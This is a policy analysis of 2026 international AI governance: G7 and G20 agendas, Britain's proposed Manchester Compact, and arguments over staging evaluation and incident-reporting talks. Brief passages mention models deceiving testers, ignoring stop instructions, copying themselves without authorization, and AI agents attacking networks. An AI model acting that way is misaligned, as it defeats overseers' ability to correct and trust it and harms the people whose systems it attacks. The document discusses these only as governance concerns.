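France again used its power to choose guests when it held the G7 presidency in 2026. It brought five non-members, India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, into the discussions, and it seated executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral AI with the leaders. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that the two companies made this proposal and that Canada backed it. The invitations gave companies a chance to influence the agenda of a forum where they have no vote.

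Security topics received more attention at the ministers' meeting in Paris that May. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* is mostly about child safety, but it also reports that ministers stressed the need to stay ahead of cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities. They agreed to keep working during the French presidency on a shared understanding of how to assess AI risks, according to The London Weekly's *G7 unites on child online safety and trusted AI adoption*.

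An update to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme under which companies voluntarily describe how they manage AI risks, came out alongside that meeting. A month later, G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Evian but did not mention the Hiroshima process in any of them, as Brookings points out. The leaders had discussed incident sharing, but they gave more prominence in the declarations to protecting children, with commitments on safe design, suitable chatbot language and action against AI-generated abuse images.

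Companies can keep filing reports under the Hiroshima framework despite the omission, because they don't need a fresh endorsement to do so. But officials have less to cite if they want to widen the scheme, for example to cover serious incidents. Part of the subject remained with the G7's cyber experts, who deal with network security. Their group is well placed to handle an AI-assisted break-in, but it is a less obvious place to report a model that deceived its testers or ignored an instruction to stop.

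### The G20 under the United States

The United States took over the G20 presidency aiming to return the forum to economics. Brazil had run 22 working groups in 2024. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the Trump administration cut the number to four: Growth and Deregulation, Energy Abundance, Innovation, and Trade. The Innovation group covers AI, other new technologies and workforce skills. A government that wanted to discuss testing AI models for knowledge of biological weapons would have to raise the topic in a group set up to speed AI adoption.

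Before the G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, a White House official said the United States would also press members not to establish AI oversight bodies. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called the argument procedural because it opposed creating bodies that could write rules and did not address what the rules should say. Canada signalled it would push for a balance between innovation and public safety. Stan expected the other members to spend the three months before the leaders' summit negotiating against the American position.

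G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles the next day. The principles advise governments to rely on existing sector regulators rather than create new ones for AI. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports unanimous backing, including from China and Russia, though this probably does not count South Africa, which was excluded from the G20 during the US presidency. The principles are non-binding and contain the usual escape clauses. For example, a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation* recommends existing sector rules "where appropriate", which allows the EU and others to sign and keep their own laws.

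The ministers at Chapel Hill also agreed on a set of AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 Research Group (2026) reproduces. The objectives include preparing workers for AI and have voluntary support from companies and research institutions. The joint statement also covers technical standards, and the principles encourage governments and industry to work more closely in vetting new technologies. A delegation could use either passage to bring up evaluation, but it would have a harder time finding one that supports incident reporting.

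Some attendees wanted more than the principles offered. The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke of a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled AI models and called for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind raised the need for international standards and oversight of cyber risks. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was much closer to the principles in wanting governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

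Security also came up in the finance meetings, which are hard for any host to limit to a single theme. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

A promise not to create new regulators has a limited effect on dangerous-capability evaluation and incident sharing. It would weigh against creating an international incident response centre of the kind Cormann described. It does not stop existing institutes from comparing test methods, or two governments from setting up a direct line for warnings, as the United States and China agreed to do later that month. Washington also does not object to domestic testing. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model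 before release, and sets up a classified process for deciding which models it covers. The American position leaves decisions about testing to national governments rather than a forum of 20 members.

G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. They are due to consider formally adopting the Carolina Principles, and Britain takes over the presidency.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

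Britain's plans for its G20 year show how quickly a host's theme can change. When Prime Minister Keir Starmer confirmed in November 2025 that Britain would host in 2027, he promised growth, fair trade and investment. The UK government's *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20* did not mention AI safety. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and on 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI "at the heart" of the presidency. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

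In the same speech, Burnham recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis the G20 formed small working groups to agree on principles, which each country then implemented itself. He said this method "worked", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). The comparison makes the AI plan look somewhat more promising than it is. In 2008 every member was losing money and wanted the crisis to end, whereas governments today disagree about whether frontier AI needs international rules at all.

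Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
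- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Incident reporting is therefore an explicit aim, and outside evaluation is nearly one. For a G20 host, this is a marked change from Chapel Hill three months earlier. But both guardrails concern what companies owe to governments, the public and independent experts. Neither commits governments to warn each other about incidents or share test results, the kind of cooperation rival states find hardest. "Incident" also has no definition yet.

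Britain has an advantage in writing the first draft. The American testing centre's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami summit. Its approach so far is cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers and hoped to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

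In a separate British effort, King Charles hosted executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch the Dumfries House Principles for AI. Under the principles, AI developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm in proportion to their role. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. They may help Burnham show that companies accept some accountability, but they cannot replace governments' consent.

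That consent is the main obstacle. The Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI but needs both the United States and China to agree. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" with good relations on all sides. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. His government has just won unanimous support for lighter rules, so it has little reason to reopen the matter in Miami.

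British officials appear to accept this. Politico's reporting, relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, suggests that Burnham will probably avoid a major move at the Miami summit and begin private talks there instead. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a group could agree on firm wording for incident reports and independent checks more easily than the whole G20. But if the United States and China stayed out, it would not bind the governments that host nearly all leading developers.

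Timing is also a difficulty. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*. He had just told the committee that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's work and pensions ministry, and that there were more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He wants international work to begin as soon as the presidency does. The G20's finance ministers and technical groups could take up incident reporting within months, before the leaders meet in Manchester.

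## The case for taking up security topics at once

Early inclusion means putting dangerous-capability evaluation and incidents on a forum's agenda from its first meetings, before governments have built trust on easier subjects. Its supporters include AI scientists from China and the West, former heads of state and, since September 2026, more than 20 serving leaders. They all think the matter is urgent, but their requests range from a conversation between technical experts to a binding treaty.

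### What supporters ask for

The most detailed plan comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the Track II meetings of Chinese and Western scientists. Participants include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice in September 2024 the group agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). As an initial step, they wanted each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents within its borders. These authorities would coordinate a global contingency plan and, through a new international body, commit to four measures:

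- registration of advanced models, with disclosures about them
- incident reporting
- tripwires, which are warning signs chosen in advance that trigger a response
- contingency plans for severe incidents

The scientists dealt with evaluation separately. Before deploying a model whose abilities exceeded a set threshold, its developer would have to make a high-confidence case that it was safe. Independent auditors would check that case. Less capable models would need only limited testing. The group left its most ambitious demand, an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, for the longer term. This plan also has stages, but it addresses incidents in the first one.

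The Global Call for AI Red Lines sets a tighter timetable, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, which are bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, and more than 300 prominent figures have signed it since its launch in September 2025. The organizers give examples, such as AI systems that copy themselves without human authorization, but they do not endorse any particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

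A red line on a model's behaviour depends on evaluation, because someone has to test whether the model will cross it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site in support of the campaign, acknowledges two difficulties. First, some red lines are hard to define precisely. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, but a ban on "power-seeking" might catch a system that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Second, the developers of today's language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a line. The post says developers should then redesign the systems, which is a lot to ask of governments that host those companies.

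On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a more modest request, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and it asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not set those thresholds. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), its 22 endorsers include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China or Britain.

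MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) asked for much less in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Writing a week before the May summit, they wanted the two presidents to start a government dialogue on AI risks. Its purpose would be to build a common understanding of possible harms and countermeasures, not "to negotiate specific outcomes." Government technical experts would discuss questions such as how best to red-team a model (attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses) to see whether it would help with biological or chemical weapons.

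Their proposal therefore puts the topic on the agenda early but asks for no early commitments. Most arguments for early inclusion make a stronger case for discussing a topic early than for binding governments early.

### Faster models and slower meetings

Supporters' simplest argument is that diplomats meet too rarely to keep up with improvements in AI models. The scientific panel's UN report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become roughly three to six times as long in the ten months between the UN Dialogue's first two sessions. The panel also says that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

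These figures show how quickly a test can go out of date, although they come from programming and exam questions and so do not directly show how fast models are getting better at helping to make weapons. According to the panel, models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, which can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. If governments had settled on a fixed set of tests in 2024, many of those tests would be of little use now. Governments would do better to agree early on procedures, such as who runs the tests and what access the testers get.

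A forum that meets once a year is slow whatever is on its agenda. Listing evaluation at the first session instead of the third starts the discussion two years earlier, but the next decision still has to wait for the next session. Moving faster requires a group that works between meetings, as the AI safety institutes do, or a trigger for unscheduled meetings of governments, as Stubb and Støre propose.

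The red lines campaign has run into this problem itself. Its organizers hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the UN Dialogue would define a clear set in July, and a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would open the way to treaty negotiations by December. In New Delhi, governments relied on voluntary measures. In Geneva, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of his four priorities, according to IISD (2026), but the co-chairs did not include them among their areas of convergence. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 24 November Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, this time within a year.

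The campaign's supporters can take this as proof that diplomacy is too slow, but it may equally show that they asked for too much in 15 months. In the same period, the United States and China agreed on an incident line, even though their rivalry is the usual explanation for deadlock. This suggests that the size of the request was at least part of the problem.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

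The UN scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI but may get it too late to act. The panel gives several reasons for the delay. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. Some models have memorized the answers to public tests, and testers lack good methods for AI agents that carry out long tasks without supervision.

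The panel's mandate does not allow it to tell governments what to do, but Guterres told them "do not wait" when he launched the report, according to UN News (2026).

The case for acting early because evidence arrives late rests on two further assumptions. One is that mistakes may be permanent, and the panel agrees that they are not always reversible. The other is that acting early does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, which is true of only some actions. Discussing test methods takes a few officials some time, but a treaty that bans a class of models could deprive countries of useful systems and would be hard to undo. The dilemma is therefore a good reason to put security topics on an agenda, but a much weaker reason to sign a ban at the first meeting.

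The argument also applies especially to evaluation and incident reporting, because both produce evidence. A government that thinks the risks are unproven has reason to want better tests and more incident reports soon. The panel includes incident reporting among the responses to the dilemma, which it calls "serious but not insurmountable". It also wants evaluation standards to mature alongside the deployment of AI agents.

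But incident reports are a limited remedy. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed them at a closed session in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarizes the ideas that gained notable support. Incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, often too late. Mandatory reporting would speed this up, but without enforcement it would only document incidents faster, and regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret a report and the legal power to act on it. For the most serious incidents, responding after detection may be inadequate however quickly the report arrives. The participants disagreed on whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive.

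Supporters of early inclusion also differ on what should come first. The post on the OECD site treats red lines as the groundwork for incident reporting. The Future Society, which helps run the red lines campaign, argues that governments need incident data to identify, refine and enforce the lines. Starting with incident sharing looks more practical, since two governments can tell each other about a break-in long before they agree on what to ban.

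### Setting up a channel before the crisis

Suppose an AI agent from an American company breaks into the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing have to decide within hours whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack by the US government. If the two governments have already agreed whom to call and what to report, Washington can explain quickly and has some chance of being believed. Otherwise, they must work out a procedure while each suspects the other. According to The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar reason for the new dialogue with China, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

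The two countries had an earlier chance to prepare. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that officials from both met in Geneva in May 2024, mainly to discuss military uses of AI, and that the government talks never resumed. The presidents discussed guardrails for AI at their 2026 summit in Beijing, according to the organizers of the red lines campaign. But the governments agreed on the incident line only in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If that attack had hit a Chinese network, the governments would have had no agreed line to use.

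This order of events also supports a rival view. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. After the Chernobyl accident, for example, governments negotiated the 1986 convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. If this view is right, supporters of taking up security topics early could spend years on agenda items that make no progress until a disaster happens.

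Their best reply is that a crisis creates political will but not procedures. After agreeing on the line, the two governments still had to "start discussing protocols", as Bessent put it in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. They could have done that work before the attack without committing to limit AI. Preparation may still fail, because governments may plan for the wrong event, and the London session found that much of today's response capacity exists only on paper. Still, setting up a channel that goes unused takes little effort compared with the harm of a misunderstanding it might prevent.

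### Whether first agendas last

Supporters also fear that a topic left out at the start will stay out, which can happen without anyone deciding to exclude it. Officials base consultation forms on the topics in the mandate, and chairs group their sessions under the same headings. Governments then send specialists in those subjects, who form working groups and ask for more time. A topic proposed later has to take time from one that already has defenders.

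The UN Dialogue fits this description, since its seven topics shaped both the consultation checklist and the sessions in Geneva. The list has lasted, and so has the vague phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". Supporters who accept poor wording to get a topic listed may be stuck with that wording for years.

In forums where the host sets the agenda, the first topics chosen have not lasted. The AI summits began with security and had moved away from it by the third meeting. Topics can also return, as Britain's plan to bring incident reporting to the G20 shows. The network of AI safety institutes continued after the summits changed theme because it had its own staff and a regular task.

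An early place on the agenda therefore matters most at the UN, where supporters will have to wait for the 2027 review to seek clearer wording, and least between Washington and Beijing, where the two presidents can add a topic whenever they meet. MacCarthy and Schonander's argument for urgency has to rest on the risk of a crisis, because missing the May summit would not have kept the topic off the agenda of later ones.

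### Empty wording, absent states and politicized science

Critics of early inclusion argue that governments will list a dangerous subject, agree on a sentence that commits them to nothing, and take credit for acting. AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, criticized the leaders' call on similar grounds. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on undisturbed. He argued that the European Union and the United States could already hold developers liable under European legislation and laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The reckless behaviour would soon stop, he said, if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

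Governments can enforce their laws while they negotiate, and a prosecution in California does not warn a hospital in Nairobi. But supporters have no good answer to the charge that talks give politicians an excuse not to use their existing powers. The leaders' call is open to this charge because its signatories include the president of the European Commission, which enforces much of the law Spielkamp has in mind. MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the problem of empty wording because they do not ask for a text, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the experts' talks had achieved anything.

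Another objection is that security topics drive states away. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding pledge, and neither the United States nor China did. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits. An adviser on the process, from the UN's disarmament research institute, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

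The fall from about 60 signatures to 35 is evidence for this objection, though it has more than one possible cause. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe, and armies have reasons for secrecy that civilian ministries may not share. All 85 countries still came to discuss the subject, though 50 declined to sign. Similarly, the Geneva Dialogue's mandate lists safety first, yet the United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings. Neither meeting shows that a topic alone keeps governments away, but specific commitments can, which is a serious problem for the red lines campaign. When the campaign began, Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* judged the United States and China unlikely to slow down for it. A year later, Trump agreed to the incident line but said he was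 reluctant to add new guardrails.

The danger to the science is harder to dismiss, because a government that dislikes red lines could easily portray the UN panel as part of the campaign for them. The panel's authority depends on governments seeing it as neutral, and its members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia. But both co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, signed the red lines call, and the campaign's organizers want the panel to publish a brief on which lines are clear and verifiable. The panel released its first thematic brief on the same day as the leaders' call, and Guterres welcomed both in the same series of posts, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

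Defenders can reply that the members serve in their personal capacity, the report represents a broad consensus among them, and its mandate requires it to record scientific disagreements. Those safeguards protect the report's content better than its reputation. In the press release for the launch (United Nations, 2026), Guterres included "the cost of waiting is rising" in his description of the report's message, which is much closer to political advice than the panel's own conclusion is. The panel could lower the risk by assessing whether a proposed line can be tested and leaving governments to decide whether to adopt it.

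The campaign's organizers also point to agreement among experts. They say participants at each workshop independently identified the same six areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety. But the campaign convened all the workshops, so this is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among unconnected groups would be. The list also includes lethal autonomous weapons, which lie outside the UN Dialogue's civilian mandate. If supporters insist on the whole list there, they give opponents a procedural reason to reject the parts the Dialogue could discuss.

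## The case for starting with easier topics

Supporters of staging think governments will get further if they begin with less sensitive topics or smaller commitments and add harder ones later. They mostly agree that AI risks are urgent. Many have studied or worked in US-China diplomacy, and most of their arguments concern talks between those two governments.

Advocates of an easy start mean different things by it. George Chen, a partner at the advisory firm The Asia Group, would leave sensitive subjects for later meetings, such as AI weapons and distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Others would take up a grave subject immediately but ask little of the governments involved. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*,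 wanted the US and China to start with how to test models for extreme risks. Dangerous-capability evaluation may therefore have to wait under Chen's approach, while Singer's would begin with a limited form of it.

### Trust, working habits and early failure

Chen expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". This makes sense for test results, because a government cannot take back a result it has shared and learns only afterwards whether the other side leaks or exploits it. Starting with material that would do little harm if leaked or exploited lets each government see how the other handles it.

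But some people who favour a modest start don't think it depends on trust. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that an incident channel only requires the two governments to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) says he thinks trust between the superpowers is out of reach but the talks can do without it. He hopes, more narrowly, for confidence that officials on the other side understand the technology and its risks. A Chinese official may lie about taking a risk seriously, but over a long technical discussion the Americans can usually tell whether his government has done real work on it.

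Events so far support Sun and Sheehan's view. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in the same month that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Trust may still matter for sharing test results, which reveal far more than a phone call about an accident.

Supporters also expect small successes to create working habits. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* advises organizers of Track II talks to begin where participants can agree, for example on technical questions about alignment, even if they disagree about US-China relations. ITIF's *China US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025) extends the idea to governments, which could test models together and report incidents without having similar laws. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Chen also argued for starting with something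 relatively easy, but his example was farm trade, and he counted AI among the contentious topics. If negotiators rank topics this way across the whole US-China relationship, they may leave AI until last.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a more concrete reason to start small. Neither government has a body with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The American safety institute has the skill but cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its member institutions do. Without suitable institutions, an endorsement from two presidents produces "a channel, not a process". A narrow technical exchange would at least force each government to decide who speaks for it and who tests models, and those arrangements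 could outlast the first topic.

The last argument is that if a first meeting goes badly, opponents in both capitals can cite it as a reason not to hold a second. Singer attributes the poor result of the 2024 talks to the Americans coming to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese came to discuss export controls. A short agenda, agreed in advance, makes such a mismatch less likely, but it would not help if a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, ended all contact.

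### What a small poll found

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research organization GovAI, tried to find out which topics are easy enough to start with. He published the results in the newsletter ChinaTalk shortly before Trump and Xi met in September 2026. His 13 respondents came from two groups:

- seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden
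- six people who work on AI safety or take part in Track II dialogues

They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, given the many ways US-China talks fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* by Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) and others from coverage of the planned dialogue.

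| Topic | Above 50% feasibility among former officials | Among the leaders on feasibility and value combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Yes | Yes |
| Using new models to fix flaws in open-source software | Yes | No |
| AI help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | No | Yes |
| Biosecurity controls on models | No | Yes |
| Risks from non-state actors | No | Yes |
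| The other seven topics | No | No |

The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and saw the topics as more urgent. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, so they differed mainly over whether diplomacy could achieve it.

Kimmel recommends starting with the weapons risks because the two governments can discuss them in technical terms and have similar interests in preventing them. The former officials, however, saw no better than an even chance of progress on these topics. Asia Society also suggests that these weapons may be the most manageable early subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants the knowledge to spread to third parties. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

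Nuclear risk scored well on both measures, although no topic on the list is more serious. The two governments had already reached an understanding on it in 2024, which probably helped. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had to reveal anything about its weapons to accept that principle. How easy a topic is seems to depend more on what a government must disclose or give up than on how serious the topic is.

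A poll of seven officials cannot give the odds of success for any topic. If one official changes a rating by a single point, the group's average moves by a seventh of a point, or about 4 percentage points on a scale where 1 equals 0% and 5 equals 100%. Kimmel writes that the two most feasible topics only "eked out" scores above 50%, so one different respondent could have changed the result.

The choice of respondents also matters. All seven officials had worked for the US government, though the success of any dialogue depends equally on Beijing. Kimmel found respondents through his own contacts and, for the second group, through referrals. People who join Track II talks probably believe dialogue can work, and veterans of failed negotiations have reason to be pessimistic. Still, the gap between the groups suggests that a proposal that sounds realistic at a Track II meeting may seem naive to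 the officials who would have to negotiate it.

### Three designs for a gradual start

Kimmel, the Costa Rican government and the NYU Center on International Cooperation have each proposed a way to start small and build up.

| | Kimmel | Costa Rica | NYU Center on International Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | US-China dialogue | UN Dialogue | UN Dialogue |
| First step | Low-cost information sharing on one or two topics | Shared terms and compatible reporting | Agreement on six headings, including frontier-model evaluation |
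| Harder step | Technical and political cooperation | Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates | Negotiation of the text under each heading |
| Date for the harder step | None | None | Months 18 to 24 |

Kimmel's working group would begin with the two governments directly discussing the incidents and risks each has observed and what each learned from them. He proposes that Washington first ask for public comments, as it did for the US-China Board of Trade after the May summit. Companies and researchers could then say which safety efforts will fall short without the other government, or what early warning signs they see in the latest open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is the least demanding of the three designs, since two governments could begin with a handful of specialists. Kimmel does not explain how the governments would know when to move to the harder work.

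Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora presented her country's plan when she opened the safety session in Geneva. According to the UN transcript, she called it "minimal viable interoperability" and listed five areas to advance before the 2027 Dialogue: shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and multilingual evaluation methods. Countries could introduce these in an order that suited their capacity. Meanwhile, governments would work towards recognizing one another's tests, audits and certificates.

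Forums have good reason to start by agreeing on shared terms, which also sounds like the easiest step. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting China's technology from foreign threats, whereas an American official might think of protecting users. Two governments could sign the same statement about safety and each believe it had agreed to something different.

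Other speakers in the same session described how much work even this step involves. Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys said his firm had tried to use an AI model to match different countries' rules and found it far harder than expected. He said one international standard treats transparency as the ability to explain a model, while the EU's AI Act requires evidence such as system logs. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, was more encouraging. He said Japan and Southeast Asian partners, above all Singapore, had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with their regional one and found many more similarities than gaps.

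The Costa Rican plan is therefore feasible for governments willing to do the detailed work, though Bogantes did not say which body would do it when she presented the plan. The plan also postpones dangerous-capability evaluation. The first stage includes multilingual tests, but a test of weapons knowledge would be added only with mutual recognition of testing, which has no date.

To deal with this problem, the NYU Center on International Cooperation proposes that governments list evaluation as a topic early and negotiate the text later. Its roadmap would have six annexes. The first, a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework", would cover shared risk categories, a common approach to testing, and thresholds for disclosure. Governments would endorse the list of annexes in the first six months, when agreeing to a heading commits them to little. This would reserve a place for evaluation, as supporters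 of early inclusion want, and give delegations more than a year to study it before negotiating the wording.

This design is the strongest on paper but the hardest to fit into the Dialogue. The center describes the Dialogue as a non-negotiating format, yet its plan ends with a negotiated text for the General Assembly. The closest official opening for such a text is the "common understandings" that the co-chairs must reach in 2027. Funding is also difficult because the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget and relies on voluntary contributions and existing staff.

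### Bioweapon testing under the 24-month plan

The center describes its phases in general terms. To see what they would mean for a sensitive test, suppose governments want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the 24 months began when the center published its plan in January 2026.

In the first six months, government delegations would discuss only whether biological risk belongs in the evaluation annex. Companies, universities and civil society groups could send written comments. The delegations would produce an agreed heading and a list of who already tests for biological risk, without anyone having to reveal test questions or scores. The list would include the British and American institutes and the Shanghai AI Lab. Singer cites an Anthropic co-founder as saying that the Shanghai lab's evaluations for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's.

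Over the next 12 months, the UN scientific panel would write technical briefs on safety thresholds and test methods. Governments, regulators and companies would discuss the briefs at roundtables, where they would have to decide what result counts as dangerous. For instance, the panel might propose a test in which beginners try to carry out a laboratory procedure with a safe microbe, as a substitute for the real task. If beginners who use the model succeed twice as often as beginners who use only a search engine, the model would cross the threshold. Delegates would not need to see any dangerous material to debate whether that threshold is too strict. The chair would publish an interim report, and contributors would send material for the draft annex.

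In the last six months, from July 2027 to January 2028, governments would negotiate from a "zero draft", revise it after regional consultations and send the final text to the General Assembly. The hardest issue would probably be whether a government whose country's model crossed the threshold would have to tell all 193 members, a smaller group or nobody. The finished annex might contain a definition, a method and a rule about whom to inform, but the first disclosure under that rule would come only after two years of work.

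Secrecy would limit who could take part. Asia Society notes that US national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. Specialists who do comparable work on biological weapons could say little at a UN roundtable. A small US-China group of the kind Kimmel proposes could speak more frankly, but the other 191 UN members would learn what was discussed only if the two governments told them.

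The plan is already behind schedule because the Geneva Dialogue did not use the center's headings. If the 24 months restarted when the new co-chairs took over in October 2026, they would end in October 2028, more than a year after the review of the Global Digital Compact opens. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) encouraged the new co-chairs to use the panel's work to guide their consultations and the structure of the second Dialogue. Doing so would preserve the scientific part of the plan even without the annexes.

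### How staging could become permanent delay

Opponents of a topic rarely need to reject it if they can postpone it. Kimmel accepts that both Washington and Beijing may want to "talk but do nothing", because talks give them something to announce after a difficult summit, make them look responsible or delay binding rules. American critics of engagement add that long negotiations preserve the status quo, which may be what China wants. Kimmel replies that the two countries still face risks they would both benefit from reducing. This is a good reason to hold talks, but it doesn't settle when negotiators should take the next step.

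Delay is particularly harmful in AI. At the pace of progress the UN scientific panel cited, leading systems would be able to complete certain software tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long at the end of a 24-month plan as at the start. Negotiators could finish the easy topics and find that the hard one had changed completely.

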